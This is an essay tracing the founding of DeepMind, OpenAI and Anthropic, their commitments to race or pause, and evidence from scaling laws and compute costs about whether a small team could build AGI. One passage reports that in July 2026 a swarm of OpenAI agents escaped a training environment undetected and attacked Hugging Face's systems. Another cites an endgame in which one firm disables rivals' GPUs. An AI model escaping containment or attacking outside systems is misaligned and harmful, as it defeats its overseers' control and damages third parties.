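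Peter Thiel funded the conference. Hassabis met him there and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people. Jaan Tallinn stayed out of DeepMind's first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company, so his part was smaller than people sometimes suggest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave Yudkowsky much broader credit. In a February 2023 tweet, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot reprinted the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on OpenAI.

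The evidence for the DeepMind claim is fairly good, because Yudkowsky helped create the conference where Hassabis found an investor, though Hassabis might have found another elsewhere. The claim about OpenAI rests on Altman's word, given during a quarrel eight years after the event. In his 2015 emails, Altman gave fear of Google as the reason and didn't mention Yudkowsky.

DeepMind's stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. It stopped being a small independent team in January 2014, when Google bought it for a reported £400 million. The founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google agreed but never published the board's members or decisions, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the board ever restrained it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks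 in 2021 without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory.

### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders explained their reasons in emails that became public through a lawsuit by one of them, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

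Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, but suggested starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A nonprofit would own the technology, and a board of five would decide how to use it when the best use wasn't obvious. His proposed members included himself, Musk and Bill Gates. That November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

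Yudkowsky had also argued in 2000 that someone would build AI anyway, but the careless rivals he described were mostly hypothetical. Altman was thinking of Google, which owned DeepMind, a laboratory whose founders had worried about AGI themselves. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

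The founders soon had the same worry about each other. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, emailed Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create one, but they wrote that the control Musk was demanding over a new for-profit company would let him become a dictator too, if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive.

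These emails are good evidence that the founders decided to build AGI because they feared someone else would build it first. They wrote most of them in private, long before any lawsuit gave them a reason to slant their account. The emails also show a weakness in the argument that careful people should build AGI first, since each founder had his own view of who counted as careful.

### How OpenAI stopped being a small team

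In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, still held views close to the small-team scenario's first two claims. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote to Musk, adding that powerful ideas came from top people. He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having but played "a less important role".

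By June 2017 Sutskever had reversed the order. He explained that a big cluster used to help a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, to run an experiment 100 times as big in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program kept improving as OpenAI added computers.

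A month later he wrote that "if our computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He still thought several key ideas were missing. But he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, so insight was no longer the scarce ingredient. His plan for OpenAI included:

- growing from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for about $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year (he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000)
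- growing from 55 people to 200 by January 2020
- spending exponentially more on hardware each year, up to a total that he thought could stay below $10 billion for AGI

A nonprofit had little hope of paying for this. Musk had wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment at its 2015 launch, so that it would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's account, reported that Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else together gave a little over $90 million. OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

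The founders and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, told Musk that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. Karpathy warned that a laboratory that couldn't match Google but kept publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it. Musk agreed but the others did not, and he left the board the next month. In December Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed drastically, and said that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

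OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control in March 2019, when it had around 100 employees. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said in an announcement at the time that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Building a product was the obvious way to pay for this but would have changed OpenAI's focus, so the company planned to license some of its technology instead.

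In 2015, Altman had imagined OpenAI as seven to ten people in a spare building. OpenAI released a product, ChatGPT, in 2022. In 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and by May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The commitment reflected a concern Brockman had expressed to Musk that January, when he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The version of the charter in ETO AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed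 within two years.

The clause addresses the main flaw in the build-it-first plan, that two careful groups can each race because of the other. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough, and rivals had no way to enforce the promise. By the time the clause might have applied, OpenAI also had investors who expected it to win.

OpenAI has never invoked its commitment to stop competing and help another project. The most obvious candidate for its help is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to put more weight on safety. In 2024 OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back Anthropic and several other rivals, including Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI, according to The Information. In April 2026 it told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according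 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Competing like this is ordinary for a company, but it is hard to reconcile with a readiness to stop and help.

That same month OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves out the promise. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commits OpenAI to cooperating, but not to giving up the lead. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It is less clear whether the old promise still binds OpenAI, since a new statement doesn't automatically repeal a charter.

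The nonprofit's control over the company was the other main safeguard. Its board used that control to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The nonprofit had the legal right to remove him, but it could not do so and keep the company intact.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ended the cap on returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on condition that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, compared the safeguards before and after and found that the charter had survived, including the promise to stop and assist, but that the nonprofit would no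 longer govern AGI once OpenAI had developed it.

A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, another review by critics, found that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. One was Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Most of the Foundation's directors, who must put the mission first, therefore also have a role in which they answer to shareholders. The same review lists four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved in roughly two years. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Critics compiled much of this record, but the board memberships and the wording are easy to check.

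Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking its founding promises and secretly turning to moneymaking. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and to send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The verdict did not address the merits, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out, so OpenAI won without a ruling on whether its change to a for-profit structure was consistent with its charitable purpose.

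### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, who had debated these questions with Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, later led research at OpenAI. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's founding dilemma: not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top, was therefore to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that other companies would have to compete on safety.

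Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, gave a more technical argument. It said that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, and that many of the dangers and possible remedies could be studied only on large models, so a safety laboratory needed models near the frontier. Anthropic also said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that in 2022 it had used the first version of its model Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

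Anthropic's founders had just spent years making language models larger, so they never held the small-team idea that OpenAI's founders had to abandon. They raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round that Tallinn led, and $580 million the following year. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023. In 2026 Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and within days Amodei called on the industry to pause development, as DW reported.

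Anthropic had two main safeguards. One was a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually most of them. The other was a policy, published in September 2023, that committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own, because it saw little use in stopping while competitors continued. The trust has not yet been tested in a serious conflict with investors, which a stock market listing would make more likely.

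Anthropic gave up a promise to stop for much the same reason that OpenAI's founders had given for starting, which was that holding back seems pointless if others will build AGI regardless.

### Does it help if careful people lead?

The argument common to these companies is more plausible than Yudkowsky's in 2000 because it doesn't require a hard, local takeoff in which the first AI to take off settles everything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects a sizable number of developers and argues that how each of them builds AI matters a great deal, because safeguards, testing and a willingness to hold a model back all affect the risk. A careful company can then do some good without being first. But the argument is also weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a careful company can't prevent a careless one from building the dangerous system unless it influences that company or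 somehow stops it.

The build-it-first idea was still around in 2026. *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, published by The Information, reports that Altman told employees that year about three proposed endgames for AI, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". This is the Singularity Institute's old plan, except that a trillion-dollar company would carry it out.

Whether a careful new company reduces the risk from AGI depends on how much it changes who leads and how much it intensifies the competition. Suppose a careless leader would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 20%. If the new company has a one-in-four chance of taking the lead from a careless one, its entry reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the extra competition makes every developer hurry and raises the risk by 3 points, the entry does more harm than good. These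 numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But even if AGI is coming anyway, that isn't enough to justify building it, because a new entrant also affects the speed of development and the number of competitors.

Amodei had warned Tallinn in 2011 that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off, and later events fit the warning well. Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Altman and Musk a reason to start OpenAI, and disagreements inside OpenAI produced Anthropic. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Each group distrusted a laboratory that had also said it would be careful, and each became another competitor. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, says the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a race-like dynamic towards more powerful models. Hassabis also worries about a "race to the bottom". At an event reported by Stanford Graduate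 School of Business (2026), he said that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

The best-documented example is the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic had been holding Claude back, partly to avoid speeding up AI development. In late 2022 OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people cited in a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

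A product that a company can ship in two weeks was already nearly finished, so this episode probably moved the release date by months at most. Google also had far more chips than OpenAI in 2017 and would very likely have built large language models without competition from safety-minded founders. The race objection is therefore strong as a claim about speed and pressure, but much weaker as a claim that AGI would have stayed out of reach without these companies.

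### What the companies say in reply

One defence is that somebody worse would otherwise be in charge. In the week of Altman's return, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on safety "Far from perfect. But way better than most alternatives". Achiam disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI, and in 2019 had strongly opposed commercialising AI because of what the incentives might do to the company. The comparison may be right, but it is with an imagined company, and every laboratory can make the same claim about the others.

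The companies also say that a leading developer can influence norms and policy. One test of this came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to Desmarais, OpenAI made its own military deal on 28 February. Some users switched from ChatGPT to Claude in protest, so the refusal brought Anthropic some commercial benefit. But the government still had a supplier, and any company that hopes to impose limits by refusing business faces the same problem when a rival will accept it.

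The events of September 2026 are better evidence of influence. Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and that companies would need an exemption from competition law for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026). By the end of November Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI could surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

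An institute without a leading model could have called for all this, as MIRI did, but it could not have offered to slow down. Being able to make that offer is a real point in favour of building, though the companies may still be unable to keep it. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

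Critics also doubt the motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a leader benefits when everyone slows down together, which gives outsiders good reason not to let the leader set the pace.

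The remaining reply is that safety researchers need to work on the strongest models, which has become more convincing as the models have improved. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment undetected, coordinated with other agents and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have observed that behaviour in the programs of 2010, or worked out its details from MIRI's mathematics. Researchers need access to a strong model to study such failures, but a company can give them that access without their having to found another competitor.

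The incident also happened at a laboratory that safety-minded people had founded. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks, shortly before the incident. Having the strongest models made the research possible but didn't ensure that the company gave it enough people or time. After Anthropic had spent five years building frontier models in order to make them safer, its chief executive, Amodei, argued for slowing down so that risk prevention could catch up with capabilities.

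## 2012 to 2026: how compute and large organisations changed the picture

The shift towards scale started with AlexNet, a neural network that Ilya Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. AlexNet won that year's leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Five years later, Sutskever told OpenAI's other founders that cleverness could not make up for slow computers.

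AlexNet seemed to support the small-team scenario. Three people trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the training took about 5 × 10^17 operations, assuming the cards did useful work a third of the time. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2000, could in principle have done that many in half a day.

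But AlexNet's central idea was old. Researchers had used networks of the same general type to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet was much larger, and its builders trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. They thought faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve it further.

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. This compute doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

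Even in 2018, the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, by OpenAI's estimate, so a small organisation with one rich donor could have afforded it.

### A formula for what compute buys

OpenAI had counted how much compute laboratories used, but a laboratory deciding whether to buy ten times as many chips also needed to know how much its programs would improve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured this for programs that predict text. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author.

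They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scored each model by its loss. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average. Lower is better. When they divided the compute well between a larger model and more training, the loss *L* followed a simple formula:

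*L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. This lowers the loss to 2.37, equivalent to a choice among about 11 tokens. Another tenfold increase lowers the number of tokens to about 8. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

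These returns were poor but dependable. The trend held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the details of a network's design mattered surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could fit the curve to cheap runs and estimate the result of an expensive one before paying for it, which nobody could have done in 2000.

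The formula predicts only how well a model guesses text. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten at some point, and the formula doesn't specify how low the loss must be for a model to do original research.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave advice on how to use the compute, which turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

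Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. They then spent the compute behind Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, on a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Part of the earlier mistake was technical. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for slowing down a model's learning, whatever the length of the run. This understated how well models could do after shorter runs, and it contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than text. (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, questioned some of the newer paper's fitted numbers and the precision it reported for them.)

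The correction was an insight that anyone could use without buying more chips. But finding it took hundreds of training runs, some of them on models with 16 billion parameters. The insight depended on hardware, which weakens the claim that insight matters and hardware does not.

### What a leading model costs

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought the final run of the seed AI might need a few days on rented hardware, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Three days on the supercomputer ASCI White at full speed would have supplied about 3 × 10^18 operations. This is a generous estimate of what he could have rented, since ASCI White cost about $110 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 150 million times as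 many.

Cheaper chips absorbed most of the difference, but the cost of training still rose a great deal. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. By these estimates, the most expensive training run cost less than $1 million a decade earlier and hundreds of millions by 2026, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Yudkowsky's couple of million would be about $4 million in today's money.

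These figures leave out most of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the cost of finished models with the total research compute of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of that compute went to other work, such as experiments and smaller models. Moravec had thought that ten people with huge machines would have too few "lottery tickets", or chances to succeed, but today's leading laboratories have both huge machines and many chances.

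Staff are expensive too. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, and energy for the small remainder. If a project costs $200 million and each researcher costs $500,000 a year, 29% of the budget pays for more than 100 researchers for a year.

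The largest technology companies spend far more still. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, and at that rate the four companies would spend Yudkowsky's couple of million dollars in under a minute and a half. Much of the money pays for serving customers, however, and some has nothing to do with AI.

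The 2000 plan looks better at its upper end. Its largest budget, $100 million to $1 billion, would at least cover one leading training run in 2026. Yudkowsky also repeated a version of John McCarthy's joke about how many Einsteins AI needed, which added three-tenths of a Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion today, so three-tenths of it would be some $10 billion. The plan moved further from what happened when Yudkowsky gave up on an industry and settled on a private team.

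### How much came from better methods

Laboratories were improving their methods while their budgets rose, so the rising budgets don't show that ideas were unimportant. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, re-ran published programs and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They thought this figure might badly understate progress, because it doesn't count methods that made entirely new abilities possible.

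In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They included a term for the year so that each parameter and each token could count for more as methods improved. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, this trend is worth as much as 22,000 times more compute.

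Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and the rest to better algorithms. Scaling mattered more, but a laboratory that had kept its 2014 methods would have fallen far behind.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data, and they warned that some methods might help only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the change to a modern type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7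 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

They then trained two types of network at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, the standard for text before 2017, and the other was the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with compute:

| Compute level | How much less compute the transformer needs than the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Weakest models compared | about 8 times |
| Stronger models in the same experiment | 29 times |
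| Typical of notable models in 2017 | about 77 times |
| Typical of notable models in 2023, with an early type of transformer | about 350 times |

The last figure comes from extending the curves far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters. Including the Chinchilla correction (3.7 times) and everything else (2.6 times) brings the total gain to about 3,360 times by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain depends on having a lot of compute. Someone restricted to 10^16 operations might have gained only 20-fold from a decade of new methods, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years.

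This disadvantages a small group with a fixed budget, because it gains less from other people's ideas as well as its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of the same research, calculates that methods that help equally at every scale account for only about 9% improvement a year.

The finding is uncertain because a small error in the measured slopes would change the total considerably, and because the experiments cover nothing invented after 2023. The history may also be a poor guide to what small machines could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large computers because their computers were getting larger. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked harder for methods that suit small machines, though nobody knows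 what they would have found.

Some of the best methods are also private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements shared by all developers added a factor of only 7.5. But developers differed by up to 61 times in how much compute they needed to reach the same ability. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of 61 equals about two and a half years of growth. This compares the most and least efficient developers, so a leader's advantage over its closest rival is presumably much smaller. Even so, it is some of the better evidence that knowledge inside one organisation can still matter a great deal.

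### Eight authors and the transformer

The transformer is the best evidence for the small-team view. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. An LSTM reads a text one token after another, so much of a large computer sits idle. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Each token takes in information from the others, weighted by their relevance to it, through a calculation called attention.

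Their experiment used very little compute by later standards. OpenAI estimated it at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^18 operations, which ASCI White could have done in a week at full speed. Several other famous ideas needed even less. Demonstrating Adam, a method for adjusting a network's parameters that most laboratories adopted, took less than an eighth of AlexNet's compute.

A few people with modest hardware can find an idea that changes the field. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone improved performance as much as using about 7 times more compute would (with a range of 3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods.

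If the eight researchers who developed the transformer had worked secretly on their own, they would still have had an excellent translation program. OpenAI calculated that the transformer matched a leading translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. But they could not have known that its advantage would keep growing at sizes they had no way to test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that any new method may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, until someone runs it at scale.

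Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the common approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 40,000 times the compute of the original transformer experiment. OpenAI first had to gather the text, write software that kept a large cluster of chips busy, and test smaller versions to check that the full run was worth paying for. None of that work required another idea as good as the transformer, but a team of eight could not have paid for it themselves.

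### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, seemed to make small teams competitive again. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as the best American models of its type, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, and it later reported that this additional training cost $294,000. V3's reported cost is close to Yudkowsky's couple of million dollars, adjusted for inflation.

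The $5.6 million covers only the chip time for training V3, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, 2,048 of which were used for the final run alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion in total, and the technical report credits roughly 200 people.

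A fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's final training run is another company's final run. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six months before V3, cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's run cost about a fifth as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says efficiency usually improves two to six times a year, so DeepSeek did very well but was not far above the trend.

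V3 was also a small run only in comparison with its rivals:

| Training run | Year | Operations | Time on ASCI White at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | half a day |
| First transformer | 2017 | 8 × 10^18 | 1 week |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 800 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 8,500 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 million years |

DeepSeek shows that a couple of hundred capable people can come close to matching companies many times their size. But its team knew what was possible because others had already done it, and could start from published methods, including the transformer. A group that hopes to build AGI before everyone else would have neither advantage for the last and hardest part of the work.

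### Insight, people and hardware

The claim that insight was the bottleneck was wrong as a forecast of how AI would improve after 2012. Most of the measured progress in language models came from more compute, with more data to match, and the people who built the models still didn't have the kind of theory of intelligence Yudkowsky was looking for.

An undiscovered method might still make most of this hardware unnecessary. The studies of algorithmic progress cover only methods that people have found, and the human brain gives some reason to think much better ones exist. By Moravec's estimate of its speed, the brain performs about 6 × 10^22 instructions in twenty years, thousands of times less computation than the training of Grok 4 used. By Kurzweil's higher estimate, it still uses about 80 times less. But both estimates are rough, and evolution did an enormous amount of searching to produce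 the brain, so the comparison doesn't show that a person could find such a method, or that it would run on a desktop computer.

A few people are enough to find an idea, but not to do all the work that follows. No group of ten has built a leading general-purpose model since GPT-3. That could change if AI systems take over most of the engineering, but the group would still need the chips.

The claim about hardware has proved the least accurate. Every leading model of the mid-2020s needed far more compute than a small charity could buy, and the amount has been growing about fivefold a year. Matching older models does become cheaper. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every 8.4 months, matching a $300 million training run will cost about $2 million five years later, even without cheaper chips, though Ho and colleagues warn against trusting their trend over such long periods.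 Yudkowsky's budget might then be enough to reproduce a leading model of 2026 in 2031. But at the present rate of growth, the leaders would by then be using 3,000 times as much compute as in 2026, and the build-it-first plan depended on being ahead of them.

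## 2017 to 2026: the argument over whether deep learning refuted the scenario

Deep learning was evidence against the scenario's claims about insight and hardware. Its implications for the last three claims are less clear: that the rise will be fast, that one project will pull ahead of the world, and that outsiders will get little warning. Yudkowsky thought the new systems supported him on these, and in October 2017 he cited a program that played Go as evidence.

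### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The program plays against itself and uses these estimates to search ahead, which usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. It then adjusts the network to match the search results, which improves the next search. MIRI (2017) reported in its newsletter that the program reached superhuman play within three days.

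Hanson argued in 2008 that a mind's power lies mostly in the content it has accumulated, which a newcomer could not quickly replace. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) replied that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. He summed up his side of their old debate as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He knew that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but people had the same rules and still needed centuries to build up their knowledge of the game.

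Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without much content. The dispute was over whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can test whether it has improved, and Karnofsky had pointed out in 2011 that general intelligence has no such rules. The project also wasn't small, since its training run was one of the largest of its day. The four Google TPU chips that MIRI's newsletter mentioned were for playing, not training.

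One reader argued in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that a sudden rise in capability may not need a seed AI that is good at AI research, because AlphaGo Zero went from random play to far above human level without rewriting its own source code. This could matter wherever a program can check its own results, as it often can in mathematics and programming.

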